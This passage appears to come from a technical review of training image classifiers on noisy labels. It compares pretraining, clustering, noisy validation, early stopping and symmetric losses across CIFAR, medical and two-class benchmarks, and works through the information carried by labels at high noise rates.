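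Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, isolated the benefit of pretraining by adding no other defence against noise. They pretrained on the CIFAR images for 100 epochs and then trained on the labels for ten, with noise rates given under the exclusion convention. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR raised accuracy from 83.3 to 88.6 percent with clean labels and from 27.3 to 57.2 percent at 80 percent noise. Barlow Twins, another label-free method, raised accuracy from 9.7 to 30.9 percent on CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise. These scores are far below C2D's, so the later training procedure still matters.

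### Friends and Foes

Zhou and colleagues start DivideMix from two networks pretrained separately, so that they do not make all the same mistakes. During warm-up at high noise, they freeze the pretrained layers and train only the classifier on top, so the noisy labels cannot alter the features. After DivideMix, they add a short second stage that gradually corrects the labels and ignores images on which the network has low confidence. At 90 percent noise, the method scored 93.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 54.5 percent on CIFAR-100. These scores are 1 and 13 points higher, respectively, than those of Nishi and colleagues' version of DivideMix, which uses stronger augmentation but no pretraining.

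Zhou and colleagues nevertheless argue that the standard benchmarks are unsuitable. Every mislabelled image belongs to one of the known classes, the correct labels are spread evenly across classes, and symmetric errors do not depend on how similar the classes are. They built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 30 percent of the images come from outside the hundred classes and another 30 percent have wrong labels, mostly from classes with related names. DivideMix scored 67.7 percent on this dataset, and their full method scored 69.7 percent. In a separate comparison of warm-up procedures on the same dataset, starting from two pretrained networks instead of random weights raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. With 40 percent of the images correctly labelled, DivideMix could apparently learn good features without pretraining.

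### Knowledge from outside the dataset

Other methods start from networks trained on outside data, so their scores partly measure what those networks had already learned. *Learning with Noisy Labels Using Collaborative Sample Selection and Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP can classify a picture without any labelled examples by comparing the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

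Miao and colleagues pretrain their own network on the CIFAR images, then judge each label by the network's loss and the probability CLIP gives to the labelled class. They fit a Gaussian mixture to both values to choose which labels to keep. During training, they also adjust CLIP's text prompts, which they represent as numbers rather than words. The method reached a test error of about 31.5 percent on CIFAR-100 with 90 percent label noise.

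| Version, CIFAR-100 | 20% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without CLIP | 78.8% | 58.7% |
| CLIP helps to select labels | 78.8% | 66.1% |
| CLIP helps, with adjusted phrases | 79.1% | 68.7% |

CLIP alone scored 63.7 percent using the class names and no CIFAR labels. The full method at 90 percent noise is only five points better, so most of its accuracy was available without any noisy labels. At 20 percent noise, CLIP made almost no difference.

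Pretraining on other data does not always help. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues started from a network trained on the correct labels of ImageNet, then trained it on CIFAR-100 with 90 percent noise. The accuracy of ELR+, a method by Liu and colleagues that holds a network close to its earlier predictions, fell from 33.4 to 23 percent. DivideMix failed almost as soon as its warm-up ended. Szczecina and colleagues found that ImageNet weights matched SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 labels but reached only 33.7 percent at 80 percent noise, against SimCLR's 57.2. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, they also tried DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels on 142 million images. At 40 percent noise, fine-tuning it gave 92.9 percent accuracy, while the best network pretrained on EuroSAT itself reached 96.2.

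Even with strong features, a classifier can lose accuracy when trained on noisy labels. *LiLAW* (2025) trains a linear classifier on a pretrained model's features for a variant of CIFAR-100, adjusting each example's weight according to its difficulty. Accuracy fell from 80.9 percent with clean labels to 73.6 percent at 60 percent noise and 53.0 percent at 90 percent noise. The features were the same at every noise rate, so the entire drop came from fitting the classifier to worse labels.

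### Naming the clusters

Suppose that pretraining has already sorted the images into clusters that match the classes exactly. The labels then only have to name the clusters, and each cluster can take its most common label as its name. If a cluster has n images, and each label is correct with probability p and names a particular wrong class with probability q, the expected lead of the correct name over that wrong one is n(p − q). Its typical random fluctuation, or standard deviation, is

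√(n · [p + q − (p − q)²]).

The table applies this to 90 percent replacement noise. It also gives the information involved in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images per cluster | 5,000 | 500 |
| Expected votes for the correct name | 950 | 54.5 |
| Expected votes for each wrong name | 450 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 37 | 7.3 |
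| Lead in standard deviations | 14 | 7 |
| Information needed to name the clusters | 22 bits | 525 bits |
| Information in the noisy labels | 2,600 bits | 12,000 bits |
| Information in the true labels | 166,000 bits | 332,000 bits |

On either dataset, a cluster would almost never get the wrong name. Ten names can be assigned to ten clusters in 10 factorial, or about 3.6 million, ways, so picking one assignment takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits. The noisy CIFAR-10 labels contain more than a hundred times that much information about the classes, but less than 2 percent of the amount needed to specify the class of every training image. Any method that recovers nearly all the true labels must therefore get most of that information from the images.

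Xue and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier on contrastive features. If the clusters are tight, fully separate and equal in size, the classifier predicts the true class of every training image as long as the share of wrong labels is below a limit. In the ideal case, that limit is

1/(1 + c),

where c is the largest share of any cluster's errors that go to a single wrong class. Under symmetric noise, c is 1/(K − 1), and the limit is the same (K − 1)/K that Priebe and colleagues found. Under pair flipping, c is 1 and the limit is 50 percent. In both cases, the condition is a positive margin. The limit becomes lower when the clusters are looser or unequal in size.

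Real clusters mix classes, but on CIFAR-10 the vote can still pick the right name when the mixing is heavy. If a cluster of 5,000 images is 60 percent cats and 40 percent dogs, "cat" leads "dog" by 100 votes on average, or 2.7 standard deviations, and will almost always win. In a CIFAR-100 cluster of 500 images with the same 60/40 split, the average lead is only 10 votes, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the wrong name would win about one time in ten.

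The argument also requires errors within a cluster to be independent. If the blurred cats from the earlier example form their own cluster, the vote will label it "dog" however many images it contains. Results on human errors suggest that this matters. At about 40 percent noise, Szczecina and colleagues found that pretraining with SimCLR added 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 when the errors were symmetric, but only 6 and 4 when the errors were human. They pretrained for 50 epochs instead of 100 in the tests with human errors, but found that most of the benefit came within the first 50.

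### How good the clusters are

Researchers have measured how well clustering recovers the CIFAR classes without training labels. They use the true labels only to match clusters to classes, choosing the matching that gives the highest accuracy.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues first tried k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on contrastive features. Their method, SCAN, trains the network to put each image in the same cluster as its 20 nearest neighbours, while a term in the loss keeps the clusters similar in size. SCAN then retrains the network on its most confident assignments. *ContraCluster* (2023) improved on SCAN's accuracy.

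More recent methods cluster features from large pretrained models. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) introduces PRO-DSC and applies it to CLIP features. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) uses DINOv2 features. Its method, ICCE, produces 50 clusterings, combines them into one, and trains a classifier on the result.

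| Clustering method | Images behind the features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (2020) | CIFAR only | 65.9% | – |
| SCAN (2020) | CIFAR only | 87.6% | – |
| ContraCluster (2023) | CIFAR only | 90.8% | – |
| PRO-DSC (2025) | CLIP's 400 million | 97% | 78% |
| ICCE (2025) | DINOv2's 142 million | 99.3% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, clustering without labels or outside images comes within three points of the 93.6 percent accuracy C2D reaches at 90 percent label noise. The noisy labels could easily be used to match ten such clusters to their classes, so a score in the low nineties is weak evidence that a method learns much else from them. Pretraining followed by mixup used 50,000 noisy labels and reached 87.5 percent, slightly less than ContraCluster achieved without labels.

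On both datasets, ICCE is more accurate than any method in the earlier tables is at 90 percent noise. If noisy votes named its 100 clusters on CIFAR-100 nearly as well as the true labels do, accuracy would be close to 89 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for Miao and colleagues' method. That accuracy would come far more from DINOv2 than from learning with noisy labels.

### What the labels still add

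Clusters need not match the distinctions a user cares about. *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021) found that many of its errors on ImageNet came from merging related classes, such as different types of bird, or televisions and computer screens. No single class name fits every image in such a cluster, so labels are needed to divide it. Nor can a method tell from the CIFAR-100 pictures alone whether a user wants the 100 classes or the 20 superclasses. Clustering methods are usually given part of this information in advance. For example, Van Gansbeke and colleagues and Baydar and Akbas both set the number of clusters to the true number of classes.

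Training on noisy labels can also improve a model that already has strong knowledge from other sources. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP used without labels to methods that tune its prompts on noisy labels. CLIP without labels was moderately accurate on every dataset, but tuning methods designed to resist noise did better.

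Separate pretraining is not essential either. At 90 percent noise, SSR started from random weights and still beat C2D with a network of the same depth, by one point on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The noisy labels contain far too little information to determine the class of nearly every image, so SSR must also rely mainly on resemblances between images. It finds these through neighbour votes and strong augmentation while training on the labels.

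## What the methods are told besides the noisy labels

The methods get information from resemblances between images as well as from the noisy labels. They also get it from the experimenter, who added the noise and still has every true label. This knowledge can affect the published scores if it is used to supply the noise rate, choose settings, decide when to stop training or justify assuming that all classes are equally common. Someone with only unreliable labels would have to estimate or guess each of these.

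### The noise rate

Han and colleagues give co-teaching the true noise rate, which it uses to decide how many examples to drop. In their MNIST test at 50 percent noise, dropping far too few or far too many examples lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Another setting did better than the true rate, but finding it required clean test labels. When the rate is unknown, they suggest inferring it from validation data.

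DivideMix does not need the noise rate to divide the data, but Li and colleagues adjust other settings to the noise. At 90 percent noise they use a higher threshold for keeping labels, and on CIFAR-10 they raise the weight of the loss on guessed labels from 0 at 20 percent noise to 50 at 90 percent. Under asymmetric noise, the network becomes overconfident during warm-up and most losses shrink to nearly zero, where the method cannot separate them, so they penalise confident predictions at that stage. A user could notice this problem in the losses without any true labels, but could not use the losses as easily to choose the right weight or threshold.

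Estimating the noise from the data is least reliable when the correct label is only slightly more common than a wrong one. F-correction first trains an ordinary network to estimate the transition matrix. In Han and colleagues' MNIST tests, it scored 79.6 percent under 50 percent symmetric noise, against 66.1 percent for standard training. Under 45 percent pair flipping, it scored 0.2 percent, against 56.5 percent for standard training. A score so far below chance suggests that the estimate swapped the correct and wrong labels. A modest error is enough to cause this when the correct label leads by only 10 points.

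Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven collections of medical images. One of them, VolMinNet, learns the transition matrix together with the classifier. Its estimates became much worse once symmetric noise exceeded 50 percent, and its accuracy dropped. Co-teaching, which was given the true noise rate, selected correct labels more reliably than DivideMix, which was not given it. Yet their best accuracies on tissue images with 50 percent instance-dependent noise were nearly equal, at 91.9 and 92.3 percent, so DivideMix's relabelling can make up for its less accurate selection.

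### Choosing settings without clean labels

Li and colleagues chose the weight on guessed labels from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using "a small validation set", but do not say whether its labels were clean. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) report in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that many earlier CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 clean images to choose settings. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) avoids the problem by using the same settings for every method, though these may suit some methods better than others.

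Some methods also use clean labels during training. According to *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025), most meta-learning methods for noisy labels, which learn how to weight or correct examples, rely on a clean validation set. The method in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* uses 5,000 clean images to learn how to correct the other labels. On CIFAR-100 at 60 percent symmetric noise, it reached 50.7 percent accuracy with 5,000 clean images and 43.5 percent with 1,000. The larger set has 50 clean images per class, close to the 55 correct labels per class that remain at 90 percent noise, but these images are identified as clean.

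Where nobody can supply true labels, the substitute is a validation set with noisy ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes this as typically the only option in practice. Under symmetric noise, it ranks classifiers correctly if it is large enough. With K classes and a replacement rate r, a classifier with true accuracy A agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

agreement = r/K + (1 − r) · A.

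A is multiplied by the margin, so as long as the margin is positive, a more accurate classifier has higher expected agreement. For example, *LiLAW* reached 75.2 percent accuracy on a variant of CIFAR-100 with 50 percent symmetric noise, with or without a clean validation set.

At 90 percent noise, differences between classifiers become hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, a classifier's expected agreement with the noisy labels is 9 percent plus a tenth of its true accuracy. Suppose two settings produce classifiers with true accuracies of 90 and 92 percent that disagree on one image in ten. On 5,000 noisy validation images, the better classifier would match only 10 more labels on average, with a typical random fluctuation of about 12, so it would score lower than the other about one time in five. With clean labels, it would match 100 more on average and almost never score lower.

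Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under class-dependent noise, a perfect classifier has the highest possible agreement with the noisy labels if the correct label is the most common one in every class. They call a small noisy validation set reliable because, with 1,000 images, the measured agreement overstates the true agreement by at most 4.8 points with 99 percent probability. But their bound on the classifier's error divides any shortfall in agreement by the correct label's smallest lead over the next most common label in any class. If that lead is 10 points, a 4.8-point shortfall allows a 48-point loss of accuracy, so the guarantee is of little use at the highest noise rates.

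Under their theorem, accuracy on noisy labels identifies the best classifier, but it can rank imperfect ones in the wrong order. Suppose pair flipping changes 40 percent of labels. A classifier with 92 percent accuracy whose errors never match the flipped labels agrees with 55 percent of the noisy labels. One with 90 percent accuracy whose errors are always the flipped class agrees with 58 percent, so noisy validation would choose the less accurate classifier.

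When label errors depend on the image, a perfect classifier can score lower on noisy validation labels than a flawed one. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred cats, a classifier that calls every cat a cat agrees with 60 percent of the labels. One that calls the blurred cats dogs agrees with 85 percent, although it is wrong about half the cats. Adding validation images with the same kind of label errors would make it more likely that the flawed classifier is chosen.

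*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) measured learned errors of this kind in text. Its dataset contains about 500,000 product titles from an online marketplace, sorted into 5,692 categories, and 15 percent of the titles are in the wrong category. A ceiling dome, for example, was listed as a pendant lamp. The researchers tested models on mislabelled products held out of training and counted how often they predicted the same wrong category as the listing. Existing methods did not remove this tendency. A noisy validation set would count such predictions as correct.

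Ordinary training reached 72.0 percent accuracy with symmetric noise in 15 percent of the labels, and 63.7 percent with the real errors. The best method improved on ordinary training by 1.3 points under symmetric noise. On the real errors, no method gained appreciably, and three, including Co-teaching+, lost between 2 and 5 points. Rączkowska and colleagues had even tuned the methods on the correctly labelled part of the validation set, which a user without true labels could not identify.

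### The stopping time

When researchers report best accuracy, they are using the clean test labels to choose the stopping time. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise, this raised the reported accuracy by 37 points.

Picking the best epoch also lets luck raise the reported accuracy. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, 90 percent symmetric noise on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes, leaves 10 percent of labels correct and puts 11.25 percent on each wrong class. No method should be able to learn the right answers from such labels without further assumptions, so the methods' general failure at this rate is not evidence against them. Yet one of them, CoDis, reached 24.5 percent accuracy at its best epoch, more than twice chance, and 1.6 percent at its last.

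Ma and colleagues also report test accuracy at the epoch that scores highest on noisy validation labels. A user could identify this epoch without true labels. These results are for PathMNIST at 50 percent noise. SCE is a modified cross-entropy loss that is less affected by wrong labels than the standard version.

| Method | Type of noise | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
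| Cross-entropy | Symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| SCE | Symmetric | 94.6% | 94.3% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | Symmetric | 92.8% | 87.7% | 82.8% |
| Cross-entropy | Instance-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| SCE | Instance-dependent | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | Instance-dependent | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

Under symmetric noise, co-teaching beats ordinary training by 31 points at the end of training. When the epoch is chosen with a noisy validation set, ordinary training leads by five points, although co-teaching's score varied a lot between runs. Under instance-dependent noise, co-teaching still leads by 13 points. For ordinary training, the epoch chosen this way was nearly the best under both types of noise, so noisy validation can still be useful when errors depend on the image. It was less dependable for JoCoR, whose accuracy under instance-dependent noise was 81.3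 percent at its best epoch and 71.1 percent at the chosen one.

One can also choose a stopping time without validation data. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. This number falls while the network learns common patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels. Their method, Label Wave, averages the count over several epochs and stops training when this average reaches its first low point.

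For symmetric and instance-dependent noise between 20 and 80 percent, Label Wave came within one point of the best epoch's accuracy. It did equally well on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose labels contain human errors, and on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. It also keeps every image available for training. At 40 percent symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 78.9 percent from setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation. Yuan, Feng and Liu say it does not work when there is very little noise, or when other safeguards prevent the rise in changed predictions, but early stopping may then be unnecessary. Label Wave largely overcomes the objection that best accuracy depends on clean labels, at least for ordinary training. It cannot raise the peak accuracy, which in their tests was only 37.5 percent at 80 percent symmetric noise.

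### Equal classes

The CIFAR classes are all the same size, and DivideMix makes use of this. To discourage the network from putting every image in one class, its loss includes a term that pulls the average prediction in each batch towards equal shares for all classes. If half the images in a ten-class collection belonged to one class, this term would pull that class's predicted share from 50 percent towards 10 percent.

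Without true labels, using the right shares means knowing in advance how common each answer is. Counting the noisy labels is not enough, because symmetric noise makes the classes look more equal than they are. Under 90 percent replacement noise with ten classes, a class that contains half the images receives only 14 percent of the labels. Its true share can be recovered as

true share = (share of labels − r/K) / (1 − r),

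but this requires the noise rate r, and at 90 percent noise it multiplies any error in the measured share by ten.

Li and colleagues do not report results without the equal-shares term, but Ma and colleagues' tests show how the full methods handle unequal classes. In DermaMNIST, one of the seven types of skin lesion is far more common than the rest. At 20 percent instance-dependent noise, ordinary training ended at 80.0 percent accuracy, co-teaching at 73.1 and DivideMix at 66.7. At 50 percent noise, the order reversed, with ordinary training at 55.4 percent, co-teaching at 65.7 and DivideMix at 66.9.

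Ma and colleagues traced co-teaching's failure at 20 percent noise to its selection rule. Early in training, the rule discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and co-teaching's accuracy on those classes was zero. Correct labels in these classes had higher losses than most wrong labels in other classes. The same may have happened on MNIST when co-teaching dropped too many examples.

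The equal-shares term alone cannot explain DivideMix's poor result on DermaMNIST. Ma and colleagues also made a version of PathMNIST in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. At 20 percent noise, DivideMix's best accuracy on this version was 93.3 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for ordinary training. If the classes in the test set were still roughly equal in size, the pull towards equal shares may have helped here.

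### Claims to need no prior knowledge

Sheng and colleagues describe CA2C as free of prior knowledge, meaning that it needs no noise rate, selection threshold or clean subset. It still needs a warm-up length, a number of candidate classes for each image, and a weight that balances two versions of its loss. They set the number of candidates to 2 and the weight to 0.99, the values that gave the highest test accuracy in their trials on CIFAR-100 at 20 percent symmetric noise. Two candidates would be useless in a two-class task, because they would include every possible answer.

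The main claim still has some support. Sheng and colleagues report accuracy over the last ten epochs, so they do not use clean labels to choose when to stop training. On CIFAR-100 with 80 percent noise, CA2C reached 41.0 percent accuracy, just above the best competing method's 40.7 percent. CA2C was therefore not at a disadvantage in that comparison, even though it uses no noise rate or threshold.

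DivideMix can be defended in a similar way. Under symmetric noise on CIFAR, it kept nearly all of its best accuracy to the end of training, and most of its settings were the same in every experiment. Li and colleagues also used the same loss weights and thresholds for Clothing1M and WebVision, two large collections of web images with natural label errors. DivideMix scored 74.8 percent on Clothing1M, against 69.2 for ordinary training, and 77.3 percent on WebVision, 12 points above the best earlier method in their comparison. Gains this large on real label errors are unlikely to come only from tuning to a known noise rate.

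DivideMix was not as stable on every dataset. On PathMNIST with 50 percent instance-dependent noise, its accuracy fell from 92.3 percent at its best epoch to 82.4 percent at the end. On Ma and colleagues' three medical datasets with real label errors, the highest average accuracies over the last epochs came from SCE and from CDR, which limits how much training changes the weights that seem to serve memorisation. Neither method selects examples or replaces labels.

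## The two-class case

Most of the experiments so far have between seven and a hundred classes, but many practical questions have only two answers, such as whether a tissue sample contains cancer. Under the replacement convention, half of the redrawn labels in a two-class task are correct by chance. As a result, 60 percent of the labels are correct at 80 percent noise, and 55 percent are correct at 90 percent noise.

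The correct label's margin over any wrong label is the same as on CIFAR-10, 20 points at 80 percent noise and 10 points at 90 percent. But at 90 percent noise, the only wrong label occurs 45 percent of the time, while each of the nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 occurs 9 percent of the time. A 10-point margin is harder to detect when the wrong label is more common.

### Information per label

Mutual information measures how much a label reduces the uncertainty about the true class. It is the uncertainty about the label before one knows the class, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With K equally common classes and symmetric noise, every label is equally frequent overall, so the first uncertainty is log₂K bits. If c is the probability of the correct label and w the probability of each wrong one, then

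information = log₂K + c · log₂c + (K − 1) · w · log₂w.

For two classes and labels that are 55 percent accurate, this gives 1 − 0.4744 − 0.5184, or about 0.007 bits. The last column of the table gives the accuracy a two-class label would need to carry as much information as the label in that row.

| Classes | Stated rate, replacement | Correct labels | Bits per label | Equivalent two-class accuracy |
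|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 0.029 | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 28% | 0.184 | 75% |
| 100 | 80% | 20.8% | 0.656 | 94% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% | 0.007 | 55% |
| 10 | 90% | 19% | 0.053 | 63.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 10.9% | 0.240 | 78% |

At 90 percent noise, a CIFAR-10 label carries about seven times as much information as a two-class label, and a CIFAR-100 label 33 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because a two-class task also needs less information. Specifying an image's true class takes 1 bit with two classes, 3.3 with ten and 6.6 with a hundred. A noisy label supplies 0.7 percent of the bits needed with two classes, 1.6 percent with ten and 3.6 percent with a hundred, so the two-class label is still the least informative. A two-class counterpart to the "90 percent noise" results would therefore use labels that are 63.5 percent accurate (to match CIFAR-10) or 78 percent accurate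 (to match CIFAR-100), rather than labels barely better than a coin flip.

### Small-loss selection with two classes

Suppose a network has learned the classes, has memorised nothing, and outputs the true frequencies of the noisy labels. A wrong label then has a higher loss than a correct one by

−ln w − (−ln c) = ln(c/w).

At 90 percent noise, this gap is ln(0.109/0.009) = 2.49 on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. With two classes it is only 0.20, because a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one has a loss of 0.80. Much smaller errors in the network's probabilities can therefore spoil the ranking.

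In a two-class task, a label's loss is below 0.69 exactly when the label names the class that the network predicts, so selecting the labels below that loss means keeping those that agree with the network. This selection gives a two-class network very little to improve on. If the network's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, agreement multiplies the odds that the network is right by c/w, which is 1.2 with two classes, 2.1 with ten and 12 with a hundred. For a network that is right on 70 percent of the images, 74 percent of the labels that agree with it are correct with two classes, 83 percent with ten and 97 percent with a hundred.

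With two classes, flipping every label that differs from the network's prediction only reproduces the network's predictions. Having two classes seems to help because a label known to be wrong can be corrected by switching it to the other class, but the evidence that it is wrong is the network's own prediction.

### Mirror images

If more than half of the labels are wrong, a learner with two classes faces a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose a labeller calls one group of pictures "cat" 55 percent of the time and another group "cat" 45 percent of the time. The data would be the same whether the first group is cats and the labeller is right 55 percent of the time, or the first group is dogs and the labeller is right 45 percent of the time.

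The algebra is short. Let η be the probability that an image belongs to the positive class and f the probability that its label is flipped. The probability of a positive label is then

q = f + (1 − 2f) · η.

Replacing η with 1 − η and f with 1 − f leaves q unchanged, so a labeller and its mirror image are indistinguishable. Symmetric noise with three or more classes does not have this problem. Once the noise passes the threshold, the correct label becomes the rarest one for each class instead of the most common. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every MNIST label wrong, each digit was missing only its correct label, so anyone who knew the noise was symmetric could have identified the digit from the missing label. This does not work with two classes, because one label is rarer whenever the other is more common.

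Researchers therefore settle the matter by assumption. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) assumes that the flip probability is below one half. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) allows the two classes to have different error rates and assumes that the rates sum to less than 1. If the errors depend on the input, the sum must be less than 1 at every input.

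The condition of Zhu and colleagues allows one class to be mislabelled most of the time. Suppose 70 percent of the positive images carry a negative label and 20 percent of the negative images carry a positive one. Positive labels then appear on 30 percent of the positive images and 20 percent of the negative ones. A classifier that predicts the most common label would call everything negative, but one that predicts "positive" whenever the chance of a positive label exceeds 25 percent would be right. In general the cut-off is

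(1 + error rate of negatives − error rate of positives) / 2.

Using it requires knowing the error rates, which Zhu and colleagues estimate from a small set of images that have both a noisy label and an expert label.

Choosing between a classifier and the same classifier with its two outputs swapped takes far fewer expert labels than that. If one is 90 percent accurate, the other is 10 percent accurate, and ten true labels will almost always show which is better. If they are 60 and 40 percent accurate, it takes about a hundred.

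### One dominant wrong label on CIFAR

With only two classes, pair flipping and symmetric noise are the same, because each class can be mistaken for only one other. The closest CIFAR-10 counterpart to two-class labels with 55 percent accuracy is therefore pair flipping at 45 percent. In both cases, all the wrong labels for a class fall on one other class, at a rate of 45 percent, and the ideal loss gap is 0.20. The CIFAR-10 task is still easier in one respect, since each label rules out eight of the ten classes. Han and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2018, averaged over the last ten epochs.

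| Method, 45% pair flipping | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| F-correction | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-paced MentorNet | 58.1% | 31.6% |
| Co-teaching | 72.6% | 34.8% |

On CIFAR-10, co-teaching gained 23 points over standard training, nearly as much as under 50 percent symmetric noise. Selection by a single network added 9 of those points, compared with 22 under symmetric noise, and the exchange between two networks added the other 14, compared with 3. A network that selects its own examples probably reinforces its mistakes faster when wrong labels look almost as plausible as correct ones. On CIFAR-100, co-teaching gained less than 3 points, compared with 16 under symmetric noise.

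F-correction scored below chance on CIFAR-10, as it had on MNIST, probably because its estimated matrix again described the labeller's mirror image.

Co-teaching did better on MNIST when it dropped a somewhat larger share of examples than the noise rate, as it did under symmetric noise. Dropping 56 percent of examples instead of 45 percent raised its accuracy from 87.6 to 97.9 percent.

DivideMix did better under a milder version of this noise. With 40 percent asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 93.4 percent and a last accuracy of 92.1 percent, compared with 85.0 and 72.3 percent for ordinary training. This noise affects only five of the ten classes. In those five, the correct label is 20 points more common than the wrong one, the same margin as in two-class labels that are 60 percent accurate.

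To get there, DivideMix needed the confidence penalty mentioned earlier, which Li and colleagues added to the cross-entropy during warm-up:

penalty = p(1) log p(1) + … + p(K) log p(K).

The penalty is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it spreads the losses out enough for the mixture model to separate them. The method also sets the weight of the loss on guessed labels to zero. Removing label refinement lowered accuracy by 5.7 points here, compared with 0.2 points under 80 percent symmetric noise. The basic version, which only divides the data and applies MixMatch, reached 86.5 percent, barely above the best epoch of ordinary training. When wrong labels concentrate on one class, more of them apparently pass the loss test, and the method has to correct them afterwards.

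Tests of this kind use noise rates below 50 percent. *Drainage* (2025) applies class-dependent noise of up to 45 percent to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Experiments with two classes of images

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, trained convolutional networks from scratch on real two-class tasks. One task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, with 30,000 training images. The other nine were to tell airplanes from another CIFAR-10 class, with about 9,000 images per task. The researchers created label noise by mixing the classes. At the highest noise level, 65 percent of the images labelled positive were truly positive, and 45 percent of those labelled negative were actually positive. On average, 60 percent of the labels were correct, which is close to flipping 40 percent of them at random.

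They compared the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, with their own loss, the barrier hinge. The CIFAR-10 figures below are averages over the nine pairings. All scores are balanced accuracies, which give both classes equal weight.

| Correct labels | MNIST, logistic | MNIST, barrier hinge | CIFAR-10, logistic | CIFAR-10, barrier hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
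| 75% | 80.5% | 97.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |
| 65% | 69.6% | 95.8% | 64.5% | 85.7% |
| 60% | 64.0% | 92.8% | 59.5% | 84.0% |

With the logistic loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within one percentage point of the share of correct labels at every noise level, as is usual once a network has memorised its training set. With the barrier hinge, the same networks, trained on the same labels, lost only four points of accuracy as the share of correct labels fell from 100 to 60 percent. So 9,000 labels with 60 percent accuracy contained nearly enough information for this task, and the low scores with the logistic loss came from the training method.

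The barrier hinge is based on a simple property. Let z be the network's score for the labelled class, positive if the network agrees with the label and negative if it does not. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant C. If labels flip with probability f, the average loss is

(1 − f) · ℓ(z) + f · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f) · ℓ(z) + f · C.

Random flips therefore scale the loss down by the margin and add a constant, so the same classifier still has the lowest loss. The logistic loss lacks this property because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows as the network becomes more confident. The barrier hinge decreases linearly over a wide range of scores, where it is symmetric, and rises steeply outside that range to keep the network's scores within it.

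A straight line also gives every example equal influence on training, whereas under cross-entropy the influence of correct labels fades as the network fits them. This difference may explain why accuracy with the barrier hinge did not fall as training went on. However, the barrier hinge scored four points below the logistic loss on CIFAR-10 when all the labels were correct.

Relabelling can also work with two classes. *Co-Correcting* (2021) tests a method in which two networks correct labels for each other. The test data came from PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled by whether they contain metastatic cancer. With 40 percent label noise, the method reached 85.0 percent accuracy, compared with 82.6 for Co-teaching+ and 68.0 for co-teaching. Its scores at lower noise rates were only one to two points higher. When there was little noise, co-teaching and Co-teaching+ were sometimes less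 accurate than standard training.

Memorisation does less harm at low noise. In an experiment from *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), 1,400 of 7,000 pictures of cats and dogs had random labels, so about a tenth of the labels were wrong. Among the larger networks, the deeper ones reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted all the random labels, so stopping at the first sign of memorisation would have given them a higher average error.

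These deep-network experiments stop at about 40 percent wrong labels, equivalent to 80 percent replacement noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues went up to 49 percent, but with linear classifiers. They used an "unhinged" loss, which is a straight line because it removes the hinge loss's floor at zero. The classifier that minimises it averages the images labelled positive and those labelled negative separately, then assigns a new image to the class whose average it resembles more. Flipping a fraction f of the labels at random multiplies the distance between the two averages by 1 − 2f but doesn't change the direction between them.

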